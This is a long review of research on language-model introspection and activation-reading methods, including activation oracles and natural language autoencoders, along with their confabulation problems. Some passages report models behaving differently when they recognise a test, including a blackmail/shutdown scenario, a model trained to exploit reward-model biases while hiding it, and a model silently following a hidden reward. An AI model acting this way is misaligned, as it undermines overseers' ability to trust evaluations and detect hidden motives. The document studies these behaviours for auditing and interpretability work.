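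Singh and colleagues first re-examine experiments in which researchers labeled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The sentences described actions such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". The model did well, but it could have done this without monitoring its activations, because the labels largely matched whether the action was wrong, which it could judge from the text. When they made new labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to ethics, accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the more common label. In a related experiment, a model had to predict how strongly its activations favored a fact it knew, such as that the capital of France is Paris, over a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. A simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of two of the names involved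 did at least as well as the model.

Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the prompt is the same with or without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the test just by noticing that something is unusual. To check, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injected thought in this case too. When "textual manipulation" was one of the possible answers, neither model could reliably tell an altered prompt from altered activations.

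This test has limits, some of which Singh and colleagues point out. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a model that monitored them might correctly detect an unusual state without knowing its source. The test also could not include the commercial Claude models, on which Lindsey got his results. But passing the test would not be enough to satisfy the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be highly reliable, but the rule would not represent anything about itself. The researchers would find the case for introspection stronger if a model also used its detection signal for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence in its answers, and if the signal covered many kinds of abnormality.

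Li and colleagues trained models that read activations to describe their own features, and found that each model explained its own features better than other models could. Singh and colleagues say this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already computes in the coordinates of its own activations, while any other model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage is real but does not require a special ability to introspect.

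The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is more than a tendency to say yes, and no single direction in activation space accounts for it. If one did, then for any concepts A and B, pushing activations from A towards B and pushing them from B towards A could not both trigger a detection, but both did in 23.3% of the pairs the researchers drew from easily detected concepts. The circuit could still be an elaborate version of the rule about the size of activations, so it does not settle whether the model represents its own state.

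A self-report can be useful without meeting the second condition. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no representation of its own workings. If a model can read its own activations more accurately than another model can, that is a reason to use it as the interpreter, even if its advantage comes from sharing the same coordinates as the activations. The skeptical case is more damaging when it shows that a report contains only what anyone could infer from the prompt, or that the report confuses two causes a listener needs to tell apart.

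### Information in the activations and in the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported a much more negative result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion weights, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. He measured the probability that a model's detection score was higher for an altered run than for an unaltered one, counting ties as half. The models scored 0.5007, and guessing gives 0.5.

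However, the activations did contain information about whether they had been altered. A linear probe detected Ferrara's changes with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the change. A model that he fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, including runs altered in directions it had not seen in training. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered. It scored 0.647 on that measure.

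These results do not contradict the other experiments in which models could detect injections, because those models were mostly much larger and their prompts described the injections in advance. A model that never changes its answer might also have something like Gemma's gates, which can keep the answer at "no" while the middle layers register a disturbance. Ferrara attributes the failure to how the model turns its internal state into words.

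Rubin, Timmel and colleagues followed the development of such a path during training in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026). They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, altered the activations for one, and asked the model which it was. Because the model has to pick a number, a general tendency to say yes cannot raise its score. Early in the model's training on text, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of this training, without any preference training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

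That is far above the 20% in Lindsey's experiment, but the task is far easier. The injected vector was four times the size of a typical activation, and the researchers chose the layer where the model did best. When they injected it six layers later, accuracy was only 37.7%. A probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in a network with random weights, compared with about 11% for guessing. The architecture alone therefore carries a trace of the injection to the place where the model answers. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could report the location without any broader ability to inspect its own computation.

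### From a disturbance to a concept

These experiments are about as favorable to the model as a test of introspection can be. In Lindsey's version, the researcher picks a concept with an ordinary one-word name, makes it much more active than the context warrants, and tells the model to look for it. The best models name it about one time in five. To explain what it has learned, a model would have to describe concepts and rules that may have no short name, without anyone telling it there is something to find.

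The ability to notice something unusual may also be of little help, because what a model has learned is part of its normal state. When a model that assumes doctors are male writes "he" about a doctor, nothing has disturbed its activations, so even a very sensitive anomaly detector would have nothing to detect. Only the tests on grammar and on giving in to "Are you sure?" concern ordinary knowledge and dispositions, and in both, the models had no advantage over an outsider.

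The wrong guesses also show that a model may confabulate when it has something to report but cannot identify what it is, giving a fluent answer built around a common word. Lederman and Mahowald could count these errors because they knew which concept they had injected. If a model said "apple" about a concept it had formed in training, researchers would have no known answer to check it against.

However, the models in these experiments had mostly not been trained to describe their activations. Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to Gemma, left its other weights unchanged, and tested the model on concepts that were not in the training data. The share of injections it both detected and named rose by 55 percentage points, with no increase in false alarms. Naming an injected word is still easier than explaining a concept, since the injection makes the model more likely to say the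 word. But such a large gain from such a small change suggests that models without this training report much less about their activations than they could.

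## Training models to describe activations from labelled examples

To train a model to describe activations, researchers need examples of activations paired with correct descriptions. People can't write these descriptions by looking at the numbers, so researchers need another source for them. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model.

OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and write a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. To score each explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict where the neuron would be active in other text, and OpenAI compared the predictions with the neuron's real activity. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which meant they accounted for most of what activated the neuron strongly, but the vast majority scored poorly.

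These explanations describe what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on periods could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. Researchers have since used similar methods to label sparse autoencoder features, and these labels make up much of the training data for models that describe activations.

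### Inserting an activation in place of a word

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, have a model interpret its own activations instead of having another model study them from outside. Both take an activation from one run of the model and insert it into another run, as if it were a word. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) applied this to the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model:

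1. Run the model on the phrase and record the activation at the last word, "Wales", in one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated names, each followed by a description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the activation at "x" with the recorded one, in the same layer.
4. Let the model continue the text. Since the pattern calls for a description, it describes whatever the inserted activation seems to stand for.

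Given an activation from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. Given one from layer 5, it described the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales. With one from layer 6, it named Diana and included the years of her birth and death. This suggests that the model combines the words of the phrase gradually over its early layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the layer 6 activation may not have contained Diana's dates. It may have identified only Diana, with the model supplying the dates as it would if someone had typed her name.

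Explanations from a model that has not been trained to describe activations are also unreliable. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, inserted sparse autoencoder features into the question "What is the meaning of the word X?" A feature is only a direction, so they had to choose how strongly to insert it. The model's explanations were contradictory when the strength was too low and generic when it was too high, for example "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The right strength varied between features, and wrong explanations were as fluent as right ones.

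The model also tended to give a meaning even when the feature had none. One feature responded to words starting with "Char", and the model described it as something to do with giving, probably from "charity", or as something charming. Neither description showed that the feature was about spelling. Asking the model to repeat the word instead of defining it worked better, but a researcher would need to suspect a spelling feature before thinking to ask that.

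These failures are unsurprising because a model normally receives word embeddings as input and has not been trained to process activations from its own middle layers as input. Further training can include these activations.

### Adapters with one number more than the activation

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the model unchanged and trained only a small function that transforms the activation before insertion. They call this function an adapter, but unlike LoRA it adds nothing to the model's own weights. In its simplest useful form, it is

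f(h) = αh + b

where h is the activation, α is a single number and b is a list of numbers as long as h. If h has d numbers, the adapter has d + 1, which is 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. In training, the researchers inserted f(h) into a question about its meaning and adjusted α and b to make the known description more probable.

One set of examples consisted of vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, calculated from requests such as "Tell me about bread" in the same way as Lindsey's concept vectors. On topics held out from training, they checked whether the model's description matched the right topic more closely than any other. It did 1.3% of the time without an adapter, 79.4% with the simple one, and 93.7% with an adapter of 16.8 million numbers.

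Another set consisted of sparse autoencoder features and their labels. The researchers tested descriptions with generation scoring, in which a model writes texts that fit a description and the score is the share of those texts that activate the feature. For Llama 3.3 70B, descriptions from the simple adapter scored 66.8% and those from a somewhat larger one 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the original labels. However, the method chose the best of six descriptions for each feature, while each feature had only one original label. A fairer comparison, which added five paraphrases of each label, raised the labels' score to 60.4%.

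The adapters could do better than the labels they learned from because many of those labels were poor. One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with dozens of others, and only 2% of the texts written from this label activated it. Without an adapter, one of the model's descriptions of the feature was "a small hill or mound of earth". With an adapter, the model described it as definitions of event listeners and callback functions, which are pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a click. All of the texts written from that description activated the feature.

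About 85% of the improvement in training error came from b, which is the same for every activation and so cannot contain information about any particular one. It seems to set the kind of answer the model gives. For example, after training on labels in capital letters, the model wrote accurate descriptions in capitals. A large drop in training error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to read activations. Tests such as generation scoring are more informative.

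Pepper and colleagues also used an adapter to look for unspoken steps in reasoning. When asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama 3.1 8B answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Across 500 such questions, an adapter trained on topics recovered the missing name in 91% of cases, compared with 56% without training. However, a question counted as a success if the name appeared in any of ten readings at any layer and position. Even for questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the trained readings contained the name, so someone who did not already know to look for it would have had trouble picking it out.

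### Activation Oracles

An adapter of this kind only explains what an activation means, but a person trying to learn from a model would want to ask other questions too. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt had trained models to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended their method to more varied training data and harder tests.

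An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with a trained LoRA adapter. Its prompt gives a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h:

new h = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h, so the added vector always has the same length as the activation it is added to. This avoids choosing a strength for each activation by hand.

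The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions a model had received before a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the passage from which the activations were taken. This last task needs no labels, because the text provides the answer, and adding it generally improved the oracles on other tasks.

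Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so it had generalized beyond its examples. It also outperformed the earlier internal methods on two other kinds of secret, though a method that used only prompts did better on one of the three tasks.

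At 21% accuracy, the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and it often answered when it had little basis for doing so, so a user would not know which answers to trust.

### Training on the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. They trained models to answer three types of question and took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods.

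The researchers trained the explaining model to describe what activates a feature of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted the feature into the explaining model's input and used the feature's label as the target output. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features that language models have described from example texts.

**What happens if an activation changes?** The examples for this question came from activation patching, which is similar to the swap that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". For example, a model ran on "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model received the sentence, the new activation and its location, and had to predict whether the output would change and what it would be. The correct answer was the model's actual output after the replacement.

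**What happens if part of the input is removed?** The researchers reused the set-up of the hint experiments, with hints such as "The answer is B". The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the other model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The researchers determined the correct prediction by running the other model without the hint.

In each case, the explaining model was trained while the model being explained stayed fixed, so a "self-explainer" here is a fine-tuned copy of a model that explains the original.

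| Question | Model explained | Self-explainer | Different model | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Changed activation | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |

For features, another language model scored similarity to the label from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of exactly correct predictions. Self-explainers also did better when the two models exchanged roles in the second and third tasks. For Llama, they scored 48.6% compared with 41.7% with changed activations, and 63.8% compared with 56.7% with removed hints.

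Self-explainers also needed less data. With less than 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores at describing itself, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24–66% of its final scores. The gap widened when the models had to describe whole activations after training only on features. Llama's descriptions predicted where the activation's direction would be active with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen's.

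These results are good evidence that training works, but it is less clear how much they support privileged access. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, including the older Llama 3 8B, described its features as well as it did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. The advantage on features therefore seems to come from using similar coordinates for activations, as Singh and colleagues argued.

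In the second task, much of the advantage did not depend on the inserted activation. A Qwen self-explainer trained without it still predicted 59.9% of outcomes correctly, more than Llama did with it. Its prompt still contained the sentence and a list of possible answers, and a copy of Qwen would have a good idea of what Qwen tends to answer. The third task had no inserted activation. The self-explainer could have ignored the hint and answered the question itself, much as the models of Binder and colleagues may have simulated their own behavior. This would still be useful because it would let a model report a hint's influence that its chain of thought might omit.

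### The text and the reader's own knowledge

A model trained to describe another model's activations can answer correctly using information that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a target model processes the words "United States", and a reader model is given the resulting activation and answers that the country's currency is the dollar. The activation may contain only the country's name, and the reader may supply the currency from its own training. In that case, the answer doesn't show whether the target has learned the currency too.

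*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether readers needed the activations to answer questions from earlier work, on topics such as currencies and athletes' sports. A reader trained by the LatentQA method answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw the original text instead also got 64%, while Patchscopes got 38%. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most types of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained reader's. A reader could therefore do well on these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

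To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people that the reader had not seen. The biographies included details such as country and favorite food. The researchers then gave each target a text that named a person but did not mention these details.

In one version, the details fit what someone might guess from the person's name, and the LatentQA reader gave the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and the reader's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. In a third version, the countries, foods and other details were invented too, and neither reading method got any answers right.

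The researchers then reversed the mismatch by training the reader on invented details and giving it activations from a target that had never seen them. A faithful reader would not have produced these details, but the two methods did so 12–50% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most about ten possible answers, so some of these answers may have been guesses, but even the guesses used names that the target had never seen.

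The complete failure with invented details is harder to interpret. When the target processes a person's name, its activations might not represent that person's favorite drink, in which case no reader could find it there. The reader might also have been unable to produce an invented name it had never seen, even if the activation represented it.

Karvonen and colleagues partly answer the objection. They repeated the test with shuffled details, using oracles built from models that had not learned those details. The oracles for open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge contained the details, so at least some of the information must have come from the target's activations. But the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when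 asked directly, so asking worked far better than reading activations for knowledge the models were willing and able to state.

A valid test has to rule out both the text and the reader's own training as sources of the answer. To rule out the text, researchers can give it to the reader without the activations. To rule out the reader's training, they can use facts that only the target has learned, through fine-tuning or more recent training data. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also suggest using questions that the two models answer differently. If the reader switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them. Researchers should also test facts that only the reader has learned, which it should not report when describing the target's activations.

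By this standard, the 94% for Wikipedia topics shows that a model can learn to translate a vector into words, but not that it can describe anything beyond the input, because the original prompts named the topics. The readings of "Plato" are ambiguous because the activation might contain only "the author of *The Republic*", from which the reader could work out the name. The secret-word test is stronger because the word was absent from the prompt and the reader had no independent way to know it. Generation scoring largely avoids the problem by checking a description against the feature's response to new texts.

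### Descriptions for which there are no labels

Even a reader that passes these controls has learned from answers that researchers could already supply. The topic descriptions started from encyclopedia titles, and language models wrote the feature labels by summarizing patterns they could recognize in example texts. If a model has a concept that nobody has identified, the training data has no label for it. OpenAI noted in its work on neurons that some might represent concepts that people do not understand or have words for.

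Taking answers from experiments relaxes this limit somewhat, because a program can remove a hint or replace an activation in any number of prompts and record what happens without anyone understanding why. But researchers still choose the questions, and learning that an answer would change from B to C does not reveal what rule the model follows. Training the reader to predict nearby words also provides unlimited examples, but it rewards the reader for recovering text, and that ability is why the tests of Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues are necessary.

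A model trained to describe activations has to generalize beyond its training labels to describe something new, and there is some evidence that such models do. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score for similarity to the label, and judged that only about 27 were clear errors by the model. Many of the others had a wrong or vague label. For example, one label mentioned technical terms for computational processes, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

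That label is better, but it describes a concept people already have, and anyone who looked at the example texts could have written it. Concepts without names are harder to describe, and training on labels may make a reader worse at describing them. The reader learns to give every activation a description like the ones it has seen, so it may describe an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one, much as the untrained model turned "Char" into charity. Natural language autoencoders are trained without labels, by rewarding descriptions that another model can use to reconstruct the activation.

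## Descriptions trained by reconstructing the activation

If a description captures everything in an activation, you should be able to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) turns this idea into a training method. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English, rather than the few directions that a sparse autoencoder produces, which still need labels.

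### How the training works

Researchers make two copies of the model they want to study and leave the original unchanged. One copy becomes the activation verbalizer. It receives an activation in place of a word, as in Patchscopes, and writes a description of up to 500 tokens. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces its best guess at the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the two copies train together to reduce

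loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

with all activations scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed the four or five things a language model would most need to track to predict what came next. For a snippet that ended partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Opus noted the unfinished title and the formal style of a historical chronicle. The researchers then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations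 from the summaries, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus never saw the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns higher rewards for those that lead to closer reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it produced after the warm start. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

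The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A verbalizer could also copy out the text before the activation, since a reconstructor could use it to recompute the activation. Descriptions sometimes quote this text, but their length limit keeps them from copying a long text in full. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in English, but their accuracy has to be checked separately.

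### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it starts the line that will end with one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same planning in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer repeatedly mentioned a rabbit when describing the activation computed at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

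To test whether the model was using this plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, Δ. They then added Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

new h = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and the edit produced the intended rhyme about half the time, for example "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description had therefore picked out something that affects the rhyme. However, Δ might just make the word "mouse" more likely in general, without replacing one plan with another.

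A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit added no odd numbers to the descriptions, so it could not have worked just by making the model more likely to say the words in the edit.

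Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector may act like a change to the prompt. The state could then be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

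### Tracing odd behavior to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply early on and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

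This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found it. In some fine-tuning examples, the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model could learn from such examples to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues and reply in it. This rule did not appear in any training text or in the verbalizer's descriptions. The descriptions did include the resulting guess about the user, and people inferred the rest.

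In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491, which was correct, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The researchers confirmed this by tracing features, as in the experiment on Dallas. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

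### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the verbalizer's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

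To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, reports that the descriptions showed awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. They also showed awareness on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of conversations with real users.

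Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether their measure changed too. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. The researchers warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant passage.

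Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all these changes in the same way. One description counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to the coding benchmark. This is evidence that the model recognized a familiar kind of problem, but not necessarily that it believed someone was testing it.

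### Auditing a fine-tuned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on a model organism, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. The auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting recognized biases.

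According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor obtained a recipe with chocolate in it, and the description of one of the model's activations mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA helped auditors connect the odd behaviors to a cause, but it did not help them find more of the behaviors. Auditors who could search the text containing the invented documents often found them almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA.

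The text used to train the NLA contained none of these documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it had learned about the study too. Like the readers that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested, it could have supplied this knowledge itself instead of finding it in the activation. The results differed by layer, which suggests that the activation mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. Another, trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work had also failed to find features for reward-model bias in later layers. An auditor may not need to know the source, because either one reveals that the model knows about the study. But the description is evidence that the model was thinking about the study while it wrote a recipe only if the knowledge came from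 the activation.

### False details

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into claims and check each against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and many false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek independent confirmation.

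During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and writing quality steadily declined, but the descriptions became somewhat more informative. For example, when another model answered classification questions about a text using only the Opus 4.6 descriptions, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Such questions can test whether an NLA is improving but not whether it reveals anything new, because a model that had the original text would do well on them.

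Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect fewer false claims over time, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims help because they tend to be the closest.

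Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects both increased during training as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of claims. These results come from different models and a different way of checking claims than the flat rate, so they don't directly contradict it. Some of the claims could also be true of what the model expected to come next, which the text before the activation couldn't confirm.

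In one of their examples, the passage says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave his name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in a single description. All three are wrong, but the last two are spelled somewhat like "Grizzell". Training may have rewarded the verbalizer for them because they indicated the right sort of name to the reconstructor.

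### Identifying an activation without describing it

The central objection to this method, raised in several papers between July and November 2026, is that a description can help the reconstructor rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Rebuilding an activation only requires enough information to identify it, and even a wrong name can help provide that.

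Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented two-part description: the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and it represents the model's decision to put bad news gently. A person would want to know the second part, which explains what the activation does. But if the reconstructor can find the activation from the first part alone, the second can be missing or false without lowering the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention such as the swap from Texas to California would expose the false claim, because the two descriptions imply different model behavior.

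They also argue that independent checks are hardest where people most need them. Researchers could confirm the explanation of the Russian replies by finding the training data. If a model has a hidden goal or is deceiving people strategically, there may be no comparable evidence to find.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The experiment used activations from 40 conversations and an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closest in direction to the real one was selected. This test favors the NLA, because someone reading a description has no real activation to compare it with.

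| Competitor of the original description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

The 95% confidence interval for the second row runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the NLA may have had no ability to tell true from false. One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made that claim false. On average, such a change increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

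The experiment assumes that the original descriptions were true. But Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. If the claim that Denamganaï changed was already false, there was no reason to expect the original to win, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test included only claims that someone could check against the conversation, so it provides no direct evidence about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive".

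*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing specific claims one at a time. The reconstructions for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected them. The true share is probably higher, because the method often missed information known to be in the activation. Probes identified the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, so many of the details were probably never in the activation. The warm-start summaries included examples from the text, and a verbalizer trained on them may have learned to supply details whether or not the activation contained them.

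Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner that also supports the objection. In that study, NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy even though some of their descriptions were more plausible than others, so accuracy alone would not have been enough to choose between them.

### Private codes

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could also come to use words in ways that nobody else would understand. Dingeto looked for this in two small artificial settings, a story and a marketplace. A program wrote the text by filling the gaps in a fixed template, so Dingeto knew what every activation could contain and could check each claim exactly.

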